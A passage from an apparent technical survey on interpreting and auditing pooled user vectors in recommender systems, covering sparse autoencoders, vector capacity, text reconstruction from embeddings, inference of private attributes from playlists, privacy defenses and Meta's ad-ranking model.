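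The list of patterns isn't unique, since one can always merge two patterns or split one. A customer who buys dog food and garden tools could fit two patterns or a single "suburban household" pattern.

The derivation covers only plain averages and fixed linear transformations of them. For transformers, Kozaczuk and colleagues rely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts as directions that can be added together. They also have to assume that the average strength of each concept changes in proportion to the pattern weights. That assumption can fail if attention changes the meaning of a purchase based on the other purchases, as when the rope appears with climbing shoes rather than dog toys.

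### Finding and naming the directions

If there are more patterns than dimensions, the patterns' directions have to overlap. Suppose a vector has only one number, which dog purchases raise and aquarium purchases lower. If hardly anyone has both pets, a value of 0.5 almost certainly means dogs, and −0.5 means fish. But a customer with equal weights for both has a value of 0, the same as a customer with neither. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes the general case of two features in one dimension. The rarer the features are, the better a ReLU can recover both, while any linear rule leaves at least half the variation in each unexplained.

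A sparse autoencoder, the tool that ProtoMIL uses to find concepts in tissue patches, looks for directions that are rarely active together:

ŵ = ReLU(W_enc u + b)

û = W_dec ŵ

The matrix W_enc and the constants b turn the user vector into a list of strengths ŵ, most of them zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction, and adding up the columns in proportion to their strengths gives the reconstructed vector û. Training minimizes

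‖û − u‖² + λ Σⱼ ŵⱼ

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes the total strength of the directions. If λ is 0.1, using another direction at a strength of 0.2 adds 0.02 to the penalty. If that would reduce the squared error by only 0.01, the direction stays off. All columns have length 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller.

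A language model then names each direction. It receives summaries of ten customers with high strengths on that direction and ten with a strength of zero, and describes what sets the first ten apart. It also gives each name a confidence score, and the researchers exclude names that score below 0.6. To find an audience such as "new parents", a second model rates how well each name fits that audience, and the system ranks customers by their strengths on the matching directions.

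### Shoppers with known patterns

Kozaczuk and colleagues used their 100,000 invented customers to test whether the autoencoder finds the right patterns. A language model created 75 patterns, such as "Marathon Runner" and "Tea Lover". Each customer received two to six of them with random weights, which determined the mix of purchases. Between 5 and 20 percent of each purchase history was noise from outside the customer's patterns.

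The researchers tested two kinds of user vectors, plain averages of product vectors and the output of SASRec, a transformer they trained to predict the next purchase. A pattern counted as recovered if one of the autoencoder's 300 directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the pattern's true direction, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. On the plain averages, the autoencoder recovered all 75 patterns. FastICA, which looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent, recovered 95 percent, and k-means, which sorts users into clusters and uses the cluster centers as directions, recovered 79 percent.

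The table shows the results for the transformer vectors. Alignment is the average cosine between a customer's estimated and true weights. The next column gives the median correlation between the strength of a single direction and the weight of the pattern it matches best.

| Method | Alignment | Correlation of single directions | Patterns recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ceiling | 0.78 | | |
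| Sparse autoencoder | 0.58 | 0.28 | 97% |
| Sparse autoencoder, similar directions merged | 0.54 | 0.54 | 95% |
| FastICA | 0.53 | 0.62 | 59% |
| K-means | 0.45 | 0.30 | 52% |
| LDA, a topic model of the raw purchases | 0.37 | 0.27 | |
| PCA, which uses perpendicular directions | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0% |

The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 patterns, far more than its rivals, but it was much less accurate about how strongly each customer followed them. Even the best linear formula fitted to the true weights scores only 0.78, the linear ceiling. A score of 0.58 is low. For the customer with weights of 0.7 for dogs and 0.3 for parenthood, even an estimate that swapped the two weights would have a cosine of 0.72.

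An auditor who reads one direction at a time would do better with FastICA, which had the highest correlation for single directions. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that the invented patterns were independent of each other, which is what FastICA assumes.

The autoencoder's lead also depended on the length of the vector. When the researchers compressed the plain averages to 16 numbers, k-means recovered as many patterns as the autoencoder, about 80 percent. From 48 numbers upward, FastICA had better alignment than the autoencoder but recovered fewer patterns. With a 64-dimensional transformer, FastICA recovered no patterns, while the autoencoder recovered 71 percent, but its alignment was only 0.41.

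This test was easier than a real audit because the histories followed the mixture formula by design, apart from the noise. The researchers also used information an auditor wouldn't have. They set the average number of active directions to the true average number of patterns per customer, and they used the true weights to match directions to patterns.

### Real purchases and film ratings

Kozaczuk and colleagues ran a test on real customers, using 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 US consumers, who had also answered a survey about life events. They counted each person's purchases in 1,864 categories over six-month periods, rescaled the counts, and compressed them into vectors of 128 numbers. The autoencoder had 512 directions, with about 23 active at a time.

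The researchers then searched for eight audiences described in words. For six of them, such as gardeners and musicians, they checked who later bought matching products. The other two were people who reported becoming a parent or moving house in 2021. Lift measures how much more common an audience's true members are at the top of the ranking than among all customers, so a lift of 2 means twice as common. The text method in the table compares the query's wording with the names of the categories a customer bought from.

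| Method | Lift, products | AUROC, products | Lift, life events | AUROC, life events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.93 | 0.705 | 5.30 | 0.715 |
| FastICA | 1.86 | 0.695 | 4.75 | 0.713 |
| K-means | 1.85 | 0.680 | 4.29 | 0.676 |
| Text method | 1.39 | 0.633 | 2.13 | 0.636 |

The autoencoder's lead over k-means was statistically significant on all four measures across five training runs. Its lead over FastICA was also significant, except on AUROC for life events, where the two tied. But the differences on products are small, and the life-event average depends heavily on only 226 new parents, because 21.5 percent of the respondents had moved, which caps the lift for movers at 4.7. The comparison also excludes anglers and photographers, because at least one method had no named direction that passed the filters.

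The autoencoder did no better than k-means at ranking film viewers. The test used a million ratings by 6,040 people from the MovieLens website, and user vectors from two transformers, SASRec and BERT4Rec. The researchers searched for 32 audiences, such as fans of Quentin Tarantino and viewers of French New Wave cinema. Coverage is the share of true audience members who received a score above zero.

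| Vectors and method | Lift | AUROC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, sparse autoencoder | 2.53 | 0.692 | 97.7% |
| SASRec, k-means | 2.16 | 0.678 | 81.1% |
| BERT4Rec, sparse autoencoder | 2.38 | 0.690 | 98.4% |
| BERT4Rec, k-means | 2.41 | 0.697 | 84.8% |
| Text method | 1.64 | 0.701 | 100% |

None of the differences in lift or AUROC between the autoencoder and k-means was statistically significant, but the autoencoder clearly had better coverage. Kozaczuk and colleagues explain that several k-means centers often describe the same group of viewers and leave other groups out. For the audience of the *Jurassic Park* films, the five most distinctive k-means directions were all named for some kind of comedy, while the autoencoder's five included a thriller, an action and a science fiction theme.

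The labels in the film test were rough. A viewer counted as part of an audience after watching at least three films whose titles contained certain words. By this rule, 1,724 of the 6,040 viewers were fans of classic samurai films, compared with 97 fans of Japanese animation. The list of samurai titles includes *Ran*, and the search ignored capital letters, so it may also have counted *Dr. Strangelove* and *Young Frankenstein*, which contain the letters "ran". Such errors affect all methods, but they make the scores harder to interpret.

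The researchers also searched for people by age, gender and occupation, which no part of the system had been given. The autoencoder's AUROC was 0.58 to 0.60, compared with 0.54 for the text method and 0.5 for guessing. The directions therefore contain some information beyond film titles, but too little to infer much about a single person. All the searches on real data looked for groups. Interpreting one customer's vector requires accurate weights for that customer, and only the artificial test measured whether the weights were accurate.

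### Sparse autoencoders in other recommenders

The other studies work inside recommenders, so some of them could test whether the decomposition keeps the information the recommender uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) replaced a transformer's internal vectors with reconstructed ones and measured how well it still predicted the next film, using NDCG, a score that is higher the closer the right film is to the top of the list.

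| Active directions per vector | Variation preserved | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | | 0.100 |
| 102 | 95.8% | 0.098 |
| 29 | 85.0% | 0.095 |
| 9 | 67.6% | 0.087 |

The version with 102 active directions gives a reader more numbers to look at than the original vectors, which had 64. With nine directions, a person could take in the whole description, but the recommendations got noticeably worse. Klenitskiy and colleagues chose the version with 102 because its directions matched film genres best.

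Even these matches varied in strength. The best direction for horror had a correlation of 0.71 with that genre, but the best for drama and crime had correlations of only 0.32 and 0.29. A correlation of 0.29 explains about 8 percent of the variation. Animation and children's films had the same best direction, which is unsurprising because many films belong to both.

Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, found that an accurate reconstruction isn't enough to preserve recommendations. When they trained an autoencoder only to reconstruct user and item vectors, the resulting top-30 lists matched the originals poorly. They therefore added a term to the loss:

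α‖e − ẽ‖² + β(ŷ − ỹ)²

Here e and ẽ are the original and reconstructed vectors, and ŷ and ỹ are the recommender's scores for a user and an item before and after reconstruction. A larger β made the lists match better but made more directions active at once. Kozaczuk and colleagues measured only how well their autoencoder reconstructs user vectors, so it is unknown how well it would preserve recommendations.

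Arviv and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to name the directions, then checked the names against genre labels. In a simple recommender that multiplies user and item vectors, the 50 films that most activated the comedy direction were all comedies. In one that scores with a neural network, 66 percent were. For crime films, the figures were 52 and 48 percent. These figures don't measure how many comedies the direction misses.

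Some directions represent popularity instead of taste. In the simple film recommender, the ten films that most activated one direction ranked, on average, in the top 4.35 percent by popularity. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to counter popularity bias, the tendency to recommend what is already popular. Kozaczuk and colleagues found directions that reflect only how much a person watches, and relabeled them so that they wouldn't be mistaken for preferences.

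In some recommenders, the user vector is a simple sum. ELSA, one of two recommenders studied in *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026), adds up one learned vector for each item in a person's history. Spišák and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder after this step and turn its directions into controls, so that a user could ask for more love stories on a date night. They report that recommendations can remain as accurate as before, but that the insertion works better in some recommenders than in others.

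Vančura and Alves (2026) avoid the reconstruction step in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* by training a version of ELSA with sparse vectors from the start. They report vectors up to 10 times smaller with no loss of accuracy, and up to 100 times smaller with a loss of 2.5 percent. An auditor then reads the same numbers that the recommender uses. A shop would have to retrain its recommender to get these vectors, whereas Kozaczuk and colleagues' method works on existing ones.

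### Random directions, split themes and invented names

In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reported that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting positions score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Shi and colleagues cite this as a reason not to rely on high scores alone. Random directions can look meaningful because customers whose vectors point the same way tend to buy similar things. A language model given ten of these customers is likely to find something they share, even if the direction is untrained.

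Kozaczuk and colleagues tested this objection on their invented customers. When they compressed the plain averages to very few numbers, such as 16, with about 19 directions per dimension, the nearly random directions did about as well as the trained ones. The trained directions did better with longer vectors, so they left the random comparison out of the tests on real data, where they used four directions per dimension.

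This reply is reasonable for averaged artificial vectors, but the paper doesn't report the comparison for transformer vectors, even artificial ones. The comparison would be most useful on the real data, because nobody knows the true patterns there and the names have to serve as evidence. K-means also ranked the film audiences as well as the autoencoder did, so success in that test doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the right directions.

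Another criticism is that sparse autoencoders can fail to recover known features of language models, as Cui and colleagues showed in 2026. The recovery of 73 of 75 patterns addresses this criticism well for data that fit the mixture formula, but it doesn't show that real shoppers fit the formula.

An autoencoder can also split one pattern across several directions. If some coffee drinkers mostly buy beans and others mostly buy machines, two specialized directions can describe both groups with a lower total strength than one shared direction plus corrections. An auditor who reads only the beans direction would underestimate the number of coffee drinkers. Splitting was a serious problem on the averaged artificial vectors with 128 numbers, where merging directions with a cosine similarity above 0.45 raised the median correlation with the true weights from about 0.35 to 0.70.

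On the real data, the researchers chose settings that kept the directions as different from each other as possible, instead of merging directions. Those settings still affect what an auditor finds. Halving the training time gave the film autoencoder several separate directions for classic Westerns, while doubling it left fewer directions with enough viewers to be named reliably.

The names can also imply more than the vectors contain. The purchase vectors record only categories and roughly how often a person bought from them, and the instructions to the language model forbid claims about prices or brands. Yet the paper's example of a name is "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers". One of the *Jurassic Park* directions is called "Low-quality 1990s action blockbuster", although the language model was given summaries of titles, years and genres, but no ratings. The label may match the films' reputation,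 but the viewing histories it was supposed to describe contain no information about quality.

To see how much the names matter, Kozaczuk and colleagues repeated the purchase test for one training run with Llama 3.3 70B instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models usually gave the same direction similar names, and the autoencoder still had the highest average lift. But its lead over FastICA on life events fell from 0.32 to about 0.03. The researchers conclude that part of the original lead came from how the language model named and selected the directions.

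The confidence filter worked poorly with Llama, which gave nearly every name a score of about 0.92. With Claude, it removed about a third of the autoencoder's film directions. Removing uncertain names makes a search more reliable but leaves gaps in an audit, since an unnamed direction could still represent something sensitive.

A direction can also have a clear name without representing a compact group of items. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026), a study of Amazon fashion products, describes a direction that a language model labeled as women's clothing. The products that most activated it were all in this category, but their vectors were widely spread. Its coherence score was 0.076, near the bottom of the range from 0.075 to 0.201.

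### From themes to purchases and recommendations

The method's most important limitation is that it only names the themes in a user vector. It doesn't show which purchases produced a theme or whether the theme changed a recommendation. The customer who asks why she saw baby clothes may learn that her vector contains a "new parent" theme, but not whether the theme came from a gift for a nephew or whether the shop's recommender used it.

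The autoencoder's encoder is linear up to the ReLU, so if the user vector is a plain average of purchase vectors and the theme is active, the theme's strength is the average of one score per purchase. Different sets of purchases can have the same average score, so only someone who also has the purchases can calculate what each one added. This calculation doesn't work if the user vector comes from a transformer, which mixes information between purchases.

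Testing whether a theme affects recommendations requires changing the theme and comparing the results. Arviv and colleagues strengthened one direction in Bob Dylan's vector, which moved him into the top 30 for listeners who mainly preferred metal. This shows that changing the direction can change recommendations, but not that the direction had influenced anyone's recommendations before.

The effect can also be tiny. Alfasi and colleagues selected six directions associated with women's fashion. Multiplying their strengths by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in the recommendations from 53 to 54 percent, and halving them instead lowered the share to 52 percent. About 97 percent of the recommended products stayed the same. The paper describes this as causal evidence, but the test covered only 50 users and didn't compare the six directions with six others. The researchers also trained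 the autoencoder on product vectors, but the paper describes changing user vectors, so it isn't clear what they changed.

If a recommender scores products by a dot product, an auditor can calculate how much each theme adds to a score. For a product with vector v, theme j adds ŵⱼ(dⱼ · v), where ŵⱼ is the theme's strength in the user vector and dⱼ is now the autoencoder's direction for that theme. A theme with a strength of 0.3 and a dot product of 2 adds 0.6 points. The part of the user vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct also affects the score, so the auditor has to report its contribution separately. Another autoencoder could divide the same score among different themes.

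For recommenders with a more complicated scoring rule, the auditor can set the theme to zero and run the recommender again. The auditor should compare the results with those from the reconstructed vector before the change, not those from the original vector. Otherwise, the auditor might attribute a product's disappearance to removing the theme when the imperfect reconstruction caused it.

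## Recovering items and private facts from the vector

Themes such as "new parent" summarize a user vector, but an auditor, or a thief who has copied the shop's database, may want to recover individual purchases, the words of a document or a private fact about a person. Recovery experiments measure how much of this information a pooled vector contains. For a plain sum of random vectors, simple arithmetic predicts the result.

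### How many items fit into a sum

Suppose a shop gives every product a random d-dimensional vector of length 1 and adds up the vectors of the k products in a basket. A product's match score is the dot product of its vector with this sum. A product in the basket scores 1 from its own vector, plus a small random amount from each other product in the basket. An absent product scores only the random amounts. Each random amount is typically about 1/√d in size, and because positive and negative amounts partly cancel, k of them add up to about √(k/d).

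With a vector of 1,024 numbers, this noise is about 0.10 for a basket of 10 products and 0.22 for a basket of 50. To list the whole basket, a decoder has to reject every absent product in the catalog. Among a million absent products, the highest score is nearly five times the typical noise, or about 0.5 for a basket of 10 and 1.1 for a basket of 50. Products in the basket score around 1, so the decoder can list 10 products with hardly any errors. With 50 products, the lowest score in the basket is only about 0.5, and some 12,000 absent products score higher.

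The limit in this example is about 20 products. Averaging the product vectors instead of adding them doesn't change the limit, because it divides the scores of products in the set and products outside it by the same number. The median customer in the Amazon experiment had 55 orders and a vector of 768 numbers, so match scores would not be enough to list the orders even if the product vectors were random.

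Much of this theory comes from research on vector symbolic architectures, which represent symbols as long vectors and combine them by addition and multiplication. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) cites an earlier finding that the catalog can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions without making retrieval less accurate. Growing the catalog from a thousand products to a million raises the largest random score only from about 3.2 to 4.9 times the typical one. A basket with twice as many products needs about twice as many dimensions.

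A small catalog can make the capacity look much larger. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) reports that a sum with 1,024 dimensions can hold roughly 200 vectors, or 100 by a stricter criterion. The catalog in this experiment was only twice as large as the set. The looser criterion accepts any vector whose cosine with the sum exceeds 2/√d, and about 2.3 percent of absent vectors do so by chance. With 200 absent vectors, that produces about five false matches, and with a million it produces about 23,000.

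Checking whether a basket contains one product is much easier than recovering the full list. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, derive how many dimensions a vector needs for testing whether an item is in a set and for estimating how many items two sets share. In the basket of 50, a cutoff of 0.5 gives the wrong answer for about 1 percent of products, so an auditor can usually tell whether a particular customer bought a pregnancy test. But if only one customer in 1,000 bought one, the cutoff would also wrongly flag about 12 of the other 999.

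### Better decoders and structured codes

Computing a match score for each product separately wastes information. Suppose products a, b and c have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and a basket holds one a and one b. The sum is (1, 1), and the absent product c has the highest match score, 1.4. But a + b is the only combination of whole products that adds up to exactly (1, 1). Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, look for a few vectors whose weighted sum reproduces the original sum, and report that this often recovers the exact items and weights.

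According to *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017), many designs store about 0.5 bits per coordinate. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) reports up to 1.2 bits with better decoders. Specifying which 50 of a million products are in a basket takes about 780 bits. A vector of 1,024 numbers supplies about 510 bits at the lower rate and 1,230 at the higher one. The comparison is rough because these rates come from other experiments, but a better decoder may still recover the 50 products that cannot be listed from match scores.

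Another approach is to design the item vectors for recovery. Deng and Raviv (2025), in *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery*, do this with two error-correcting codes:

- A Reed-Solomon code, a type also used on compact discs, gives each item a code of N symbols. Any two items have the same symbol in fewer than K places.
- A Hadamard code turns each symbol into a block of N numbers. The blocks for different symbols are perpendicular, so they don't interfere when added.
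- The decoder reads from each block of the sum how often every symbol occurs there. It then searches for the items whose codes fit all these counts.

For example, suppose the nine possible codes are 000, 111, 222, 012, 120, 201, 021, 102 and 210. If the first place contains one 0 and one 1, the second contains two 1s, and the third contains one 1 and one 2, the only pair of codes that fits is 012 and 111.

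The method always works for up to (N − 1)/(K − 1) distinct items, which is two here. It can fail with three items. For example, {000, 111, 222} and {012, 120, 201} both have one 0, one 1 and one 2 in every place, so their sums are equal. Deng and Raviv give a similar example with seven items, one more than the limit for that code.

A vector of 1,024 numbers has 32 blocks of 32. With K = 4, this layout allows about a million different items and guarantees recovery of any 10. Random vectors typically allow about 20, but here the guarantee covers every set of 10, and the decoder doesn't have to test a million candidates. The guarantee also holds with limited noise and any number of repeats. With random vectors, 100 bags of dog food add noise of about 3 to the score of a pram, which hides the pram unless the decoder subtracts the dog food first.

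These codes are useful when engineers want to recover the set from its vector, but less useful for recommendations, where dog food and dog toys should have similar vectors.

### Reconstructing text from its embedding

Exact recovery is harder when items have similar vectors. If a basket contains one pram, and that pram's vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the vector of a pram not in the basket, the absent pram will still score about 0.9. A decoder can easily tell that the customer bought a pram, but it is harder to tell which one.

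Even so, researchers have recovered exact wording from learned vectors. A text embedding is a pooled vector whose items are words or pieces of words, called tokens. The tokens usually interact before pooling, so the vector can also contain information about their order. *ctELM* (2026), which decodes embeddings of clinical trials, traces work on recovering private information from embeddings back to 2020. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which generates a text and then repeatedly corrects it by comparing its embedding with the target embedding. In its best setting, vec2text reconstructed 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly.

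In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the same method to two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and allowed up to five corrections. The table gives the percentage of texts reconstructed exactly, ignoring capitalization and some differences in spacing.

| Texts | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
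|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

Elaasar and Lopes did not run the decoder without an embedding or with the wrong one, so we don't know how much text it could reproduce using only common phrases learned in training. Those phrases alone could hardly account for 379 exact matches among the 800 health-related texts, so the embeddings must contain much of the wording. But the texts were prompts about health, not patient records, and the high rate for this category may only reflect repetitive phrasing, such as "What are the symptoms of...".

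The rates are lower than in 2023, but the texts and decoder settings differ, so this doesn't show that newer embeddings are safer. Elaasar and Lopes trained each decoder only once, and more training or a wider search might recover more. They also didn't measure how often the decoder recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details when it got the full text wrong.

Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, a 2025 method that needs only a few examples to align a company's embeddings with those of a separate text generator. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no training on examples from the company. But all the reconstruction methods in this overview need access to the embedding model or some matching pairs of texts and embeddings.

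A short sentence is also much easier to reconstruct than a purchase history. Elaasar and Lopes reconstructed single texts, but a user vector may average the embeddings of 55 product descriptions, so a shop can't use their success rates to estimate how many purchases someone could recover from it.

### Packing a thousand tokens into one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) studied how much text a single vector can hold at most. They kept a language model's parameters fixed and, separately for each text, optimized a vector placed in front of the model until the model could reproduce the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens.

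The size of the vector limits how many tokens it can hold. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes up to about 17 bits, so the vector can hold roughly 1,931 tokens. The smallest Llama model in the study, which has vectors of this size, reached 512 tokens.

Predictable text needs fewer bits from the vector because the model can already predict part of it. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens of ordinary books but only 792 tokens of random words, even though the vector supplied a similar amount of information in both cases, about 4,870 bits for the books and 4,540 bits for the random words.

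Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if at least 99 percent of its tokens were right, but they gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1 percent of tokens correctly with this help, but only 0.4 percent when it had to continue from its own output. The few errors were mostly in the first two tokens, and without the help they threw off everything that followed.

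Tarasov and colleagues therefore added one token at a time and continued only while the model could reproduce the whole text without help. They still fitted an average of 1,438 tokens into one vector, which confirms the large capacity, but each vector was optimized to store one particular text for one particular model to read. A shop calculates a user vector by averaging or with a network trained to predict purchases, and neither method is designed to preserve every item.

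A vector optimized for storage may even harm the performance of a model that uses it. When Tarasov and colleagues placed such a vector before the original text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the right continuation from four options fell from 62 to 41 percent. The model still had the full text, so missing information can't explain the drop.

They then blocked the model's access to the vector in different layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored the accuracy but made the model unable to reproduce the text. The vector received the most attention in late layers, yet blocking it in any one of those layers changed little, so attention weights were again a poor guide to what affected the output.

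### Inferring private attributes from playlists

Someone may be able to learn a private fact about a person without recovering any items. *From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can infer 15 attributes from public Spotify playlists. The attributes were demographics (age, country, economic situation, gender, marital status and occupation), habits (alcohol, smoking, sport and having a premium account) and five personality traits.

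The data came from 739 users with over 10,000 playlists, about 14 per user. The researchers described each playlist by 111 numbers, mainly statistics about its songs, such as the average tempo. They then compared several ways to combine a user's playlists:

- Simple classifiers made a prediction from each playlist, and the researchers averaged these predictions.
- A pooling model encoded each playlist and used the sum, mean and maximum together.
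- A Deep Sets model learned how to combine the playlists.
- Graph models first let playlists that shared songs exchange information, even between users, and then used one of these two ways to combine each user's playlists.

The researchers put all of each user's playlists in either the training data or the test data, so the models could not simply recognize a user they had seen in training. The table shows the macro F1 score for eight attributes.

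| Attribute | Best simple classifier | Pooling | Deep Sets | Graph with Deep Sets | Reported baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Smoking | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Premium account | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
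| Extraversion | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The graph model with Deep Sets had the best average rank and scored about 0.38 for age, 0.50 for gender and 0.60 for marital status. But its lead was often small, and simple classifiers were clearly better at predicting openness and premium accounts. With only 739 users, a more complex model doesn't always learn a better way to combine playlists.

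The baseline probably makes the results look stronger than they are. Cecconello and colleagues call it a random classifier, but its scores for the personality traits range from 0.04 to 0.20 and hardly vary between test groups. These scores look more like those of a model that always predicts the same class. If a trait has three classes, guessing each class in proportion to its frequency should score about 0.33. In that case, 0.44 for neuroticism is a modest improvement, and 0.25 for openness is worse than guessing.

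Playlists therefore seem to contain some information about these attributes, but too little to infer them confidently for one person. The study also doesn't show what Spotify's own user vectors contain, because the researchers trained their models specifically to predict these attributes.

### Interpreting success and failure

A successful recovery shows that the vector contains the information, provided the decoder couldn't have guessed it. Researchers can test for guessing by giving the decoder another person's vector. If it still gives the right answer about the original person as often, the answer came from the decoder's general knowledge.

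A failure to recover items is harder to interpret because the decoder may be too weak. Match scores can fail on a sum that a joint search could decode. Tarasov and colleagues measured how much the decoder matters by shortening Llama-3.1-8B and briefly retraining it. The model could read 97 tokens from a vector with one layer, 400 with four layers, and 1,438 with all 32. They optimized new vectors for each version, so these numbers describe the combined capacity of the vector and its decoder.

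To prove that information is missing from a vector, an auditor has to show that different sets produce the same vector, as {000, 111, 222} and {012, 120, 201} do. If the auditor tries three decoders and none recovers the information, the auditor can report only that those three failed.

Even recovering information perfectly from a vector doesn't show that the system uses it. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claims about what a network represents, and treat recovering a feature as a different claim from explaining what causes the output.

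### Noise, decoys and access

Adding random noise to stored vectors can make recovery harder, but the amount needed may be large. For the basket of 10 products stored as 1,024 numbers, the decoder starts to fail when the largest false score reaches about 1, which takes random noise of about 0.18 in every coordinate. The noise vector is then almost twice as long as the basket vector.

Such noise also adds an error of about 0.18 to the score of every product the shop might recommend. If three baby purchases give a pack of baby clothes a score of 2.4, the error hardly matters. Noise therefore hides single purchases better than it hides habits reflected in many purchases. This helps keep recommendations accurate, but it also means someone may still be able to infer that the customer is a new parent.

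Noise also makes contributions harder to trace. Suppose deleting one order lowers a product's score by 0.1, and the shop adds fresh noise to each vector it calculates. The difference between the scores before and after has an error of about 0.25, which hides the effect. Averaging over 100 pairs of runs would reduce the error to 0.025, but anyone who could obtain that many copies of the vector could also average out the noise that protects the data. If the readout is linear, using the same noise in both runs avoids the problem because the noise cancels when the scores are subtracted.

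Cecconello and colleagues tested noise on playlist data instead of on a pooled vector. They either strongly altered features that Spotify calculates, such as tempo and loudness, or removed them. Neither defense reduced the models' performance much. They left the other features, such as genre and release year, unchanged, and averaging over many playlists may have canceled part of the noise.

Adding decoy playlists worked better. One decoy per user lowered the F1 score by 0.10 on average over ten attributes, and four lowered it by 0.12. But the researchers chose and adjusted the decoys to mislead a particular model they knew, so the effect might be smaller against another one. Decoys also put false items into a person's history. If a recommender used this history, its suggestions might get worse, and someone tracing a suggestion might arrive at a playlist the user never made.

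Shortening the vector is another possible defense. With 256 numbers instead of 1,024, the noise in match scores doubles, and the largest false score for 10 products rises to nearly 1. But a shorter vector also gives the readout less information.

Elaasar and Lopes did not test any defenses, and they recommend evaluating noise and shorter vectors before relying on them. They also advise organizations to give stored embeddings access controls and retention rules similar to those for the source text. These measures do not reduce accuracy, and authorized auditors can still trace the original vectors.

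## Removing items from systems in use

Someone can test whether a purchase influenced a recommendation by deleting the purchase from the history, running the system again and comparing the results, much as researchers do with patches of tissue slides. A company can do this with its own recommender, but its customers can only use the controls on the website. Anyone with an open language model can delete documents from a prompt and rerun it as often as they like.

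### How Meta pools a person's history

*Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's ad-ranking model, which uses up to three months of a person's interactions, drawn from more than a billion items. For each item, the model looks up one or more rows in a table of learned vectors and adds those rows together. If a feature contains several items, such as the categories of a product, the model usually adds their vectors too.

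The model adds a vector for the time of each interaction, then passes the entries through one of three modules. One multiplies each vector by the same matrix, one is a transformer that lets the entries interact, and one is the attention pooling from "Set Transformer" with 32 seeds. The model then takes dot products between pairs of vectors from all its features, and a final network turns the results into the probability of a click. The history is therefore not a plain sum, and an old click on a pizza ad can contribute differently to the score of each new ad.

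Attention weights would be a misleading measure of these contributions. Zheng and colleagues padded short histories with empty entries so that all histories had the same length. The transformer gave 46 percent of its attention to these empty entries, and 42 percent after the researchers changed how the model represents items.

That change addressed a problem with the table, which has too few rows for every item to have its own. Many systems assign items to rows at random, so a pizza ad may share its vector with an ad for garden hoses. Half of Meta's ads also leave the system within six days. As new ads replace them, the same row comes to represent different products.

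Semantic IDs assign rows by content instead. One network turns an ad's text, image or video into a vector, and another converts this vector into a series of codes, from coarse to fine. In the paper's example, the first code might stand for food, the first two together for pizza, and the first three for pizza ads in English. The model then represents the ad as the sum of one row for each of these levels, so it can apply what it learned from older pizza ads to a new one. Compared with random assignment, this lowered the prediction error by 0.41 percent for ads that were not in the training data and by 0.05 percent for all ads. Meta considers an offline improvement of more than 0.02 percent significant.

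Semantic IDs make it easier to see which kind of item a vector represents but harder to identify the exact item. Two ads with the same codes have the same vector in this part of the model, so nobody could tell from that vector which of the two a person had clicked.

### Copies and swaps in a live system

Before measuring the effect of removing an item, an engineer needs to know how much the output varies for unrelated reasons. Zheng and colleagues tested this by entering exact copies of ads into the live system under new ID numbers. They divided the difference between the two predictions by their average. For example, if the model predicts click probabilities of 1.1 percent and 0.9 percent for two identical ads, the relative difference is 0.2.

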